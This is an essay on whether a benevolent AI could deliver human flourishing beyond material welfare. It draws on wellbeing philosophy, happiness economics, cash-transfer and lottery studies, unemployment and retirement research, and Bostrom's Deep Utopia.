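# Whether AI can deliver human flourishing beyond material welfare

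## What would a benevolent AI be asked to provide?

Human flourishing means a life going well as a whole, including health, relationships, purpose, character and satisfaction. Material welfare is narrower and means having the goods and services that money buys, including food, housing, medicine and safety. Philosophers and economists have long asked how far material welfare leads to flourishing. A benevolent AI is one that is capable and sincerely aims at people's good. If such an AI managed production, ran services such as hospitals and schools, and made many public decisions, it could plausibly end poverty, much disease and most drudgery. It is much less clear whether it could also give people lasting fulfilment or would only remove the material obstacles to it.

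The scenario leaves aside whether anyone can build a benevolent AI. An AI that aims at people's good would still need some account of what that good is, and people soon disagree about it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the world after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can), argues that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. It also argues that the popular goals of curing cancer and solving energy don't address the hard questions.

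### The economic problem and the permanent problem

The economist John Maynard Keynes asked a similar question early in the Great Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He looked past the slump by projecting compound growth over a century. Capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times, and he estimated that technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no large increase in population, he thought humanity might by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or at least have the solution in sight.

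Keynes divided human needs into two classes, and his forecast concerned only the first. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours' situation. Relative needs are those people feel only because satisfying them would lift them above their neighbours, and these may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. Economists now speak of positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them, or a higher rank, than others. For absolute needs, Keynes foresaw a point at which people would rather spend their further energies on something other than economic gain, not a day when nobody wanted anything more.

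Keynes called the question of how to use leisure humanity's "permanent problem", and he dreaded it because he thought evolution and habit had fitted people to strive. He saw the rich of his day as the first to face the problem and thought most of them had failed, though his impression of a class he knew is thin evidence. He expected later generations to manage better, and meanwhile to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The short week never came. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that Keynes did not foresee that working hours would stop falling in the 1980s, or that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains from then on.

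A benevolent AI in charge of distribution could correct that. Keynes raised a harder problem in the essay, as a joke. He recalled the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to a heaven full of sweet music, where she would do nothing for ever and leave the singing to others. Keynes remarked that life will be tolerable only for those who take part in the singing.

### From basic needs to flourishing

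At a minimum, people would ask a benevolent AI to meet their basic needs, the things anyone must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else they want from life. Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) ranks needs by urgency. Hunger and thirst come first, then safety, then love and belonging, and each need comes to dominate a person's behaviour once the more urgent ones are fairly well satisfied. A starving man imagines Utopia as a place with plenty of food and expects that, if he were fed for life, he would never want anything else. Maslow thinks the man is mistaken, which suggests that people used to scarcity may ask an AI for much less than they will later want. Maslow drew mostly on clinical experience, complained of a serious lack of sound data and offered the theory as a programme for research, so the exact order of the needs deserves little weight.

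In *Physical Health and Autonomy*, the social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) define serious harm as a fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation, which is not the same as unhappiness. To avoid it, people in any culture need physical health and autonomy, in the minimal sense of being able to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough gives eleven more specific requirements that follow from these two. A competent manager could supply many of them, such as clean water, protective housing, health care and economic security. But the list also includes a secure childhood and "significant primary relationships", so even basic needs go beyond material welfare.

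Doyal and Gough's list also leaves out much of a full life. It omits sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them, and it omits religion for a similar reason. But it includes a more demanding level of autonomy, "critical autonomy", which is the capacity to question the rules of one's own culture and work with others to change them. This requires political freedom. Des Gasper, a scholar of development ethics, objected that including it stretched an argument about avoiding harm much too far. He argued that a short list suits agreeing on minimum requirements, while a broad one suits describing a good life, and that blurring the two tasks weakens both. Gough called the criticism well taken but continued to defend the two levels of autonomy.

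*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) bases its broad account of flourishing on six domains from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. He counts five as ends in themselves: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and relationships. The sixth, financial security, is a means of sustaining the others. This matches the usual view in philosophy, described in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. An AI that made everybody rich would therefore have secured the one domain that is valued as a means to the others.

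### What an AI can and cannot hand over

Some ends can be supplied from outside more fully than others. Medicine can be delivered, and a more capable AI can deliver it better. If an AI designs an antibiotic, makes it cheaply and gets it to the patient, the infection clears whether or not the patient knows where the drug came from.

An AI can only make it easier for people to spend time with friends. It can shorten the working week, look after a sick parent for the evening and run a late train, but the friends still have to turn up, and some people with a free evening will spend it alone.

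Friendship is a constitutive good, meaning that it consists partly in what the person does, so nobody else can simply provide it. In a review of research on chatbot companions, Ruan and colleagues write that people in close relationships confide in each other, accumulate shared experiences over years, and inconvenience themselves for each other. In one of their examples, Alice picks Bill up from the airport even though she dislikes driving. An AI could send a car instead, though Alice could still choose to go herself. With the car, Bill would get home just as quickly and Alice would have an easier evening, but it would not do for their friendship what Alice's trip did.

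Ruan and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can be a person's friend, because chatbots have no fears or memories of their own to share and forget what their users have told them. The forgetting is an engineering limit and may not last. Whether an AI could ever have something at stake in a friendship is a deeper question, but the point about constitutive goods holds either way, because a friendship with an AI would still require the person to take part. Greater intelligence would not remove that requirement, just as an AI's ability to write a better novel than Alice could would not make it true that Alice wrote one.

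The boundaries are not sharp. Recovery from a stroke takes the patient's own exercise as well as drugs, and starving people have little energy for friends. Much of what an AI could deliver would also give people more access to goods it could not deliver.

### How the answer depends on the theory of wellbeing

How much of flourishing is constitutive depends on what makes a life go well. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of this into three kinds, based on pleasure, satisfied desires, or an objective list of goods. His classification remains standard, though papers such as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses it, and the cases below come from that entry.

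Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure chiefly by its duration and intensity. If he was right, the source of a pleasure doesn't matter. Friendship is valuable for the enjoyment it brings, and a drug or a tireless artificial companion that brought the same enjoyment would be just as good. A benevolent AI could then, in principle, provide everything wellbeing requires. Robert Nozick attacked this implication with his imagined "experience machine". Hedonists also observe that people who aim at pleasure tend to miss it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. In practice, then, the AI might do best to work indirectly and leave people with projects they care about for their own sake, though a hedonist would still count those projects as means to pleasure.

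A story about a soul waiting to be born illustrates the problem with Bentham's arithmetic. The soul can choose either a fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasures are simply added up, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Many people reject this conclusion, though some accept it. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, but critics reply that this lets in a value other than pleasure. The problem is a practical one for an AI in charge of a society, because long, mild contentment may take far fewer resources to provide than anything else.

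On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want. An AI can bring about many of the things people want, such as a cure or a quiet street. But some desires are to do something oneself. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, not just have the experience of writing it, and no AI can satisfy that desire for them. So an AI could deliver a good deal, but how much depends on what people want. It might also try to change what people want. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If every additional satisfied desire improved a life, addiction to this drug would be an improvement, and an AI could raise wellbeing by creating cravings it could easily satisfy.

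Desire theorists can avoid this problem by giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or by asking what a person would want if fully informed. The second reply also handles the case of an orphan raised to be a monk, who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. An AI could at least tell him about the lives he was refusing. Information would help less with John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. An AI that declined to help her count would need some standard of a good life other than her desires.

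Objective list theories offer such a standard. They hold that certain things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. How much a benevolent AI could provide depends on the good. It can supply any fact on request, but understanding takes a person's own effort, and friendship consists entirely in people's own participation. Critics call such lists elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Another is to put autonomy on the list. Accepting a theory of what is good for people also does not by itself justify imposing it on them.

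Aristotle's account of the best life leaves an AI the least to provide. He called that life *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing, and thought it consisted in something people do. He argued that the characteristic activity of human beings is using reason, and that their good lies in using it well, in accordance with the virtues. An AI might provide safety, schooling and free time for this, but it could not be brave or just in someone's place. A well-known weakness of the argument is that it appears to infer what is good for a human being from what makes someone a good example of one. A person might agree that the best examples are virtuous and still prefer pleasure or power.

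None of these theories has become the consensus. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that AI developers not choose among them and instead treat pleasure, satisfied desires, worthwhile goods and virtue as parts of one process that tend to support each other. They often do, but when they conflict, as when someone is content with a life that has little worthwhile in it, an AI running public services would still have to act on one answer or another.

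### Opportunities and psychological needs

The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, offers a way to limit what the AI must decide. Sen distinguished functionings, the things a person actually does and is, from capabilities, the functionings a person could really achieve if they chose. Capabilities depend on more than resources or legal rights. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but no real freedom to do so, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Pleasure is also an unreliable guide, because people living in deprivation often lower their expectations to cope with it. An AI that relied on their reported contentment would leave them deprived.

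On Nussbaum's version, a state owes its adult citizens capability rather than functioning. Someone who fasts has the same empty stomach as someone who starves, but could eat. Robeyns, a philosopher who works on the approach, holds that everyone should have the opportunity to take part in religion and community, and also the option to be an atheist or a hermit. A benevolent AI that followed this standard would aim to provide real opportunities and leave the results to the people concerned, with exceptions for children. The standard suits constitutive goods well, since opportunity is all that anyone could provide. But the AI could meet it while a large part of the population remained lonely. An opportunity for friendship also depends on other people being willing, which no public service can guarantee.

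In self-determination theory, the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci propose that people everywhere must satisfy three psychological needs to be well. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes autonomy as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions, competence as a feeling of mastery, and relatedness as a sense of belonging and connection. Autonomy here is an experience, whereas Doyal and Gough treat it as an ability. Researchers usually measure all three needs by questionnaire. In *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing*, for instance, respondents rated statements such as "I have a say in what happens" and "I feel loved and cared about" on a scale from 1 to 7.

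People satisfy these needs largely through their own activity, and others can support or thwart them. Much of the evidence that Ryan and Deci review comes from schools. Johnmarshall Reeve and Hyungshim Jang found that students reported more autonomous motivation when teachers listened, left time for independent work and gave hints to students who were stuck, and less when teachers told them the answers and issued directives. In an experiment by Reeve and Ching-Mei Tseng, students had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol with a controlling teacher than with a neutral one, and lower levels with a supportive teacher. Ryan and Deci are reviewing support for their own theory, and many of the studies are correlational, so motivated students may partly bring out the better teaching. Still, the pattern recurs across ages and countries.

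The theory supports giving people guidance as well as autonomy. Students do best when teachers combine support for autonomy with structure, meaning clear expectations, suitable challenges and useful feedback. Adding options does little by itself, since people gain no sense of ownership from choosing among things they don't want, and they can feel autonomous with only one option if they accept its value. Applying this to AI, Laukkonen and colleagues propose shifts in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of longer-term flourishing. They would count it a success when an AI helps someone complete a task while building the skill to do it alone. That is a sound aim for a tutor, whose students are there to learn, but it fits other services less well. Someone with a leaking roof may just want it mended and lose nothing by letting a machine do it.

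## How do people fare when freed from want or from work?

No society has met all its members' material needs without their work. The nearest evidence comes from people who have part of what a benevolent AI would offer. High earners, lottery winners and people on guaranteed incomes have the money, pensioners have the free time and usually an income too, and unemployed people have the time but not the money. Extra money generally does people some good, sometimes for years, but the benefit is usually small. Losing a job does serious harm, while retiring mostly does not, so a lack of work cannot be the only reason unemployed people are unhappy.

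### Income and happiness

The economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). Within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people, but Americans were no happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s, even though average incomes had grown greatly. One common explanation is that people compare their incomes with other people's, so most feel no richer when everyone's income rises.

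Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With surveys from many more countries than Easterlin had, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as the gap between rich and poor people within a country would predict. Satisfaction had also risen with income in Japan, a favourite example of growth without happiness, once they allowed for changes in the Japanese survey's questions. They agreed that the United States was an exception. Easterlin replied that happiness does rise and fall with booms and slumps, but that over ten years or more it did not rise more in countries that grew faster. The dispute is partly about which countries and years to include, and it remains unresolved.

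Researchers have had a similar argument about individuals. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton concluded from more than 450,000 US survey responses that emotional wellbeing stops rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found no plateau when he prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to report how they felt at that moment. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found that average happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling a low income goes with about the same gain as doubling a high one. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, at about $100,000. The paper suggests that the miseries remaining at that point may be ones that a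 high income does not relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

The levelling-off may not be real. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier survey instead of estimating it from the phone data. When Arslan estimated the shape from those data, a straight line fit the unhappy group about as well as a bent one. *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) objects to the causal wording. The phone data compare different people on different incomes, so they cannot show that pay rises would help an unhappy person up to $100,000 and then stop helping.

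These findings concern a change in how quickly happiness rises with income, but the overall rise is small. In the phone data, median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's survey, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. Everyone in the phone study had a job, so the results may not carry over to people rich enough to stop working.

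### Meaning in richer and poorer countries

The Global Flourishing Study measures much more than how people feel from day to day. For the first round, mostly in 2023, Gallup surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. They answered twelve questions, two for each of VanderWeele's six domains, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report average scores of 8.10 in Indonesia, 7.37 in Nigeria, 7.11 in the United States, 7.10 in Sweden and 5.89 in Japan. People in many rich countries reported more financial security but less meaning, poorer relationships and less concern with doing good for others. Meaning in particular was lower where national income per head was higher.

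Life satisfaction hardly varied with national income. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions from the same survey. One, Cantril's ladder, asks people to place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to the best. These answers rose with income per head, with a correlation of 0.58 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.05 for satisfaction with life as a whole and −0.08 for how happy people usually feel. Perhaps the image of a ladder makes people think of wealth and rank. The satisfaction question is also the better guide to flourishing as a whole, according to *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* (2026).

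This pattern doesn't show that wealth makes life less meaningful. VanderWeele and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they warn that translation and habits of answering surveys differ between countries. They think the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of the pattern. People who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on flourishing, compared with 6.86 for those who never attended. If religion is the explanation, AI could make a poor country rich without reducing its people's sense of purpose, though the added wealth wouldn't give purpose to those who lack it.

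The first round included no low-income countries, so it can't show how much people gain by escaping extreme poverty. Later rounds question the same people again, which should help researchers separate causes from effects. That will be harder than they hoped, because only 62 per cent of participants took part in the second round, and fewer than a quarter did in Hong Kong (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026, *Cohort update*).

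### Windfalls and the hedonic treadmill

Richer people may be happier because money makes them happy, because happy people earn more, or because good health helps with both. Windfalls help separate these explanations because they come closer to an experiment. They also test hedonic adaptation, the idea that people get used to a change in their circumstances and drift back towards their earlier level of happiness. Part of the explanation is that aspirations rise with income, so people come to see former luxuries as necessities. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. If adaptation were complete, ending poverty would make people happier for a few years and then leave them feeling much as before.

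In the classic study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed only 22 winners of the Illinois lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners at 3.82, a gap that chance could easily explain. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend or hearing a joke. The paralysed people rated their happiness at 2.96, well below the other two groups, though writers often cite the study as evidence that people adapt to anything. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they did not observe anyone adapting.

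A much larger Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), found that the benefits of a win can last. It compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. In 2016, 5 to 22 years after they had played, Statistics Sweden sent them a questionnaire with a covering letter that did not mention lotteries. The 3,362 people who responded had won a total of $277 million after tax.

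A prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could be due to chance. The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading and was, if anything, larger among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, at 0.058 standard deviations. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than surveying the same winners every year would provide.

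Greater satisfaction with their finances seems to account for most of the winners' gain in life satisfaction. When Lindqvist and colleagues held financial satisfaction constant, the effect on overall life satisfaction shrank by 73 per cent. Winners' satisfaction with their friends, relatives and health improved less, if at all. There was weak evidence that they enjoyed their spare time more, and earlier research on the same lotteries had found that winners worked slightly less for years afterwards. Few had won enough for a new way of life. Over twenty years, $100,000 provides about $6,000 a year, a useful supplement to a wage.

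### Guaranteed income

An AI-run economy would more likely pay people regularly than hand out prizes. The research organisation OpenResearch began the largest US trial of such payments in November 2020. It gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900. The $1,000 payments raised that income by about 40 per cent.

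*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in work. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The study found no overall improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs across 35 features of work, from pay to stress. Phone diaries showed no clear change in how much time recipients spent with friends, children or anyone else, though they may have spent slightly less with their boss.

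In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and in better spirits than the control group. By the second year the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though that could be due to chance. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security, and no improvement in mental health after the first year. These gains faded even though the payments continued. Vivalt and colleagues note that hedonic adaptation would predict this.

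The averages may hide gains for some people. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a US think tank, broke down the results by age in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* and found that recipients in their twenties spent much of the time they took from work on education. Vivalt and colleagues consider the evidence for this only suggestive. Parents reported supervising their children better, and OpenResearch's *unconditional cash study* quotes a recipient called Max, who used to work twelve-hour shifts and was now "always at their school". But in the diaries, recipients recorded no more time on childcare than the control group. They may have used the same hours better, or just felt better about themselves as parents.

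A German trial had quite different results. From 2021 to 2024 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month, and researchers compared them with 1,580 people who were not paid. All the participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when the trial began and had modest incomes. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 per cent. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler et al., 2025) reports that the money raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. The payments totalled €43,200 per person, but their effect on life satisfaction was more than ten times that of a $100,000 prize in Sweden. Eighteen months after the last payment, recipients were still almost as far ahead of the control group as they had been during the trial.

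Recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, slept longer and felt more autonomous. According to the broadcaster DW, they kept working an average of 40 hours a week and were more likely than the control group to change jobs or begin studying.

Nobody knows for certain why the two trials had different results. Bohmann and colleagues note that their recipients lived alone and could spend the money as they wished, whereas the American payments went into households averaging three people. Germans also have near-universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state. The Americans were poorer, but this does not obviously explain the difference, since poorer people would normally gain more from the same sum. Savings may have contributed. The German recipients saved about a third of the money, which would have left a typical recipient with around €14,000 when the payments stopped,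 while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs.

The German result is also the less secure of the two. The treated group was small, its members knew they had been lucky to be chosen from about two million applicants, and they rated their own wellbeing. Bohmann and colleagues checked for such biases and think they explain little of the result. An earlier trial in Stockton, California, which paid 131 people $500 a month for two years, gives their finding some support. Recipients reported less mental distress than the control group, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*.

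Hedonic adaptation seems real but incomplete. In Sweden and Germany, the gain in people's satisfaction with their finances shrank over time, while the gain in their overall life satisfaction lasted. People may get used to having money sooner than they get used to what it lets them do, such as seeing friends or sleeping properly. If so, the benefit of an AI's payments would depend heavily on how people used them.

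### Losing a job

The best-known study of life without work, *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), describes an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Villagers borrowed about half as many books from the library in 1931 as in 1929, although it had stopped charging. Men stood about in the street and struggled to account for their days. The women, who still had households to run, walked noticeably faster than the men. But the village was also very poor, and the researchers found the most apathy in the families with the least money. So we can't tell from this study alone whether people suffered from idleness or from hunger and worry.

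As Bohmann and colleagues summarise it, Jahoda later identified five things a job provides besides pay: a structure to people's time, social contact, a collective purpose, status and activity. The researchers suspect that their own recipients did well partly because they kept their jobs and so lost none of these. On Jahoda's account, if AI replaced everybody's wages, people would still need to get these five things elsewhere.

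Later research has partly separated the effect of losing income from that of losing status and activity. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years for *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998). Men who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives, and their lost income explained only a small part of the drop.

The loss of activity seems to matter less than one would expect from Marienthal, at least to how people feel during the day. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed Germans to rate how they had felt during each episode of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people while doing similar things. But they spent the hours of the working day on things that most people enjoy more than work, so over the whole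 day the two groups felt about equally good.

People do not fully adapt to unemployment. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) used fifteen years of data on about 24,000 Germans. Life satisfaction fell when people lost their jobs and, on average, had not fully recovered even after they found new ones.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a paid job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality to which Marienthal belongs. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023), Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start work either at once or some months later, and also compared them with similar people in other towns. The people with jobs had higher incomes and more security. They also reported more of the things on Jahoda's list, including daily structure, contact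 with others and a sense of being valued, but their physical health did not change.

The participants gained pay and occupation together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had also wanted work in a society where most adults have it. The state had created the jobs, and an AI-run government could do the same, but such jobs might not help people as much if they knew a machine could do the work better.

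### Retirement

Like the unemployed, retired people don't work, and many have lost income, but few people think they should be looking for a job. In the Global Flourishing Study, retired people averaged 7.32 on flourishing, compared with 7.20 for employees and 6.51 for people who were unemployed and looking for work. Retired people are older, and flourishing rises with age in many countries, so retirement itself may add little to their score. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people need a job to flourish.

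In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans as they retired. Life satisfaction changed little on average for people who went straight from a job into retirement. It rose markedly for those who had been unemployed, although retirement hardly altered how they spent their days and did not make them much richer. The difference was that neither they nor anyone else now expected them to work. This is probably the best evidence that loss of status causes a large share of the harm of unemployment.

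Retirement can harm some people. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at the age of 62, when they can first claim a public pension and many stop working. They attribute much of this increase to retirement itself. The increase is small, but a satisfaction survey would miss it because it includes only people who are still alive.

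A pensioner also differs from a young adult in an economy that no longer needs workers. A retired nurse can look back on forty years of work. She has friends from the wards and habits formed over decades, and people generally feel that she has earned her rest. A twenty-year-old who never needs a job would have to find all of this elsewhere.

### When everyone is free at once

The unemployed people in these studies lived in societies where most adults worked, and some of their unhappiness came from being the exception. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that British people who had lost their jobs were less unhappy if more people in their region or household were also out of work. The effect of unemployment also varies widely between countries. In the Global Flourishing Study, the gap in flourishing between employed and unemployed people was 1.50 points in the United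 States but only 0.09 in Kenya, where it could be due to chance. If nobody needed to work, much of the stigma of unemployment might disappear.

Marienthal is a reason for caution, because most of the village was out of work and people still became apathetic. But they were short of food, had grown up in a society that expected men to earn a wage, and had not been taught to see their idleness as an achievement. Universal leisure with plenty to live on would be a different experience, and possibly a better one.

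Free time is also worth more when other people have it. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim used large US surveys to compare moods across the week. Unemployed people felt better at weekends and worse again on Mondays, much as workers did, in large part because their friends and families were free at weekends. If AI freed everyone from work, it could make each person's leisure more valuable, an effect that no trial with scattered recipients can measure.

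In the 1970s the Canadian government and the province of Manitoba offered a guaranteed minimum income to every household in the town of Dauphin. Evelyn Forget (2011), in *The Town with No Poverty*, found that hospital admissions fell by 8.5 per cent relative to similar people elsewhere, including admissions for accidents, injuries and mental illness. But the scheme only topped up low incomes, and most people in Dauphin kept working.

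The trials were also temporary, so the fact that recipients kept working is weak evidence of what they would do with a permanent income large enough to live on. A thirty-year-old who receives payments for three years would be unwise to abandon a career, because the money will stop and an employer may ask about the gap. Researchers have also been unable to follow a generation that grew up without expecting to work. The evidence about such lives is still not much better than Keynes's impression of the idle rich.

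## Can life have purpose when AI does everything better?

Retired people have no job, but they still have things to do, such as digging the garden or driving a grandchild home from school. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well, and nobody needs to do even these small tasks. He asks what would then give life meaning.

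### From plenty to a "solved world"

Bostrom describes four successive stages. In a post-scarcity world, everyone has ample food, housing and other goods, though people might still have to work to produce them. In a post-work world, machines produce these goods, and hardly anyone can sell their labour because AI does everything better and more cheaply. People would still have reasons to make an effort, such as keeping fit or learning a language. In a post-instrumental world, those reasons disappear too, because human effort serves no practical purpose. The last stage is a plastic world, in which people can reshape almost anything at will, including their own bodies and minds.

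Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem, according to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*. His remedy is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. Such a culture has precedents. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* points out that eighteenth-century aristocrats did not work for pay or look to work for meaning. But they had servants to command and a rank to keep up, which a whole population could not have.

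"Deep redundancy", the post-instrumental problem, would make human effort unnecessary even in leisure. Nobody would need to run to stay healthy or study to learn Italian, because tiny robots could condition the body during sleep and an AI could edit the language into the brain. Browsing in shops would be a poor way for someone to find a coat if an AI could predict her taste better than she could. Even if she runs for the calm it brings rather than for her health, in a plastic world she could have that calm without running.

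Bostrom thinks AI could outdo people even at raising children. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes his imagined AI nanny, which is emotionally responsive, suitably stimulating and even flawed in ways that help a child develop. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers the implication that parents who sometimes snap at a child might be selfish to insist on doing the job themselves when the robot would never snap. He is not convinced, because many of a child's daily needs are small and the value of caring for one another could outweigh the harm of doing it somewhat worse. The argument for the nanny also treats an upbringing as a service that anyone could supply, whereas a child may want her own father at bedtime even if he reads the story badly. The AI could still take over at three in the morning.

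In a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wondered whether people without these necessities would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom is optimistic all the same, and in the interview he lists the goods that would remain. He begins with pleasure. People picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress and dismiss it, but he thinks they might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology could offer. He calls raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important item on the list. Next he adds "experience texture", meaning pleasure taken in something, such as contemplating beauty or understanding a truth.

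That still leaves people with nothing to do, so Bostrom adds artificial purpose. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and the goal requires her to use a club. People in utopia could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking the AI for help. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, notes that mountaineers already do this, since people would consider it cheating to take a helicopter up Everest.

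Some people want a purpose they have not just made up. Bostrom says other people can supply one. Suppose Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. Ann then has a real reason to do it, because sending a robot would not give Ben what he wants. Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing Bostrom, gave the example of a wedding speech. A couple may be disappointed if their friend has an AI write it, however good it is. Traditions can work the same way, since a community that had robots perform its rituals would not be keeping them up.

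Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky. One person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save, but the two of them would have manufactured the need. A grandmother's wish to see her grandchildren isn't manufactured in this way, and no advance in AI would let a machine make the visit for them. In a plastic world she could take a pill to stop minding whether they came, but she might well not want to stop minding. The larger threat to such purposes is that people may come to prefer artificial company. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, and says it is hard to tell whether the disgust many people feel at it is insight or prejudice.

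He ends with what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are present in the daytime but too faint to see against the sun. Urgent needs now keep people from noticing these values, and once those needs are gone, people could reasonably give the values more weight.

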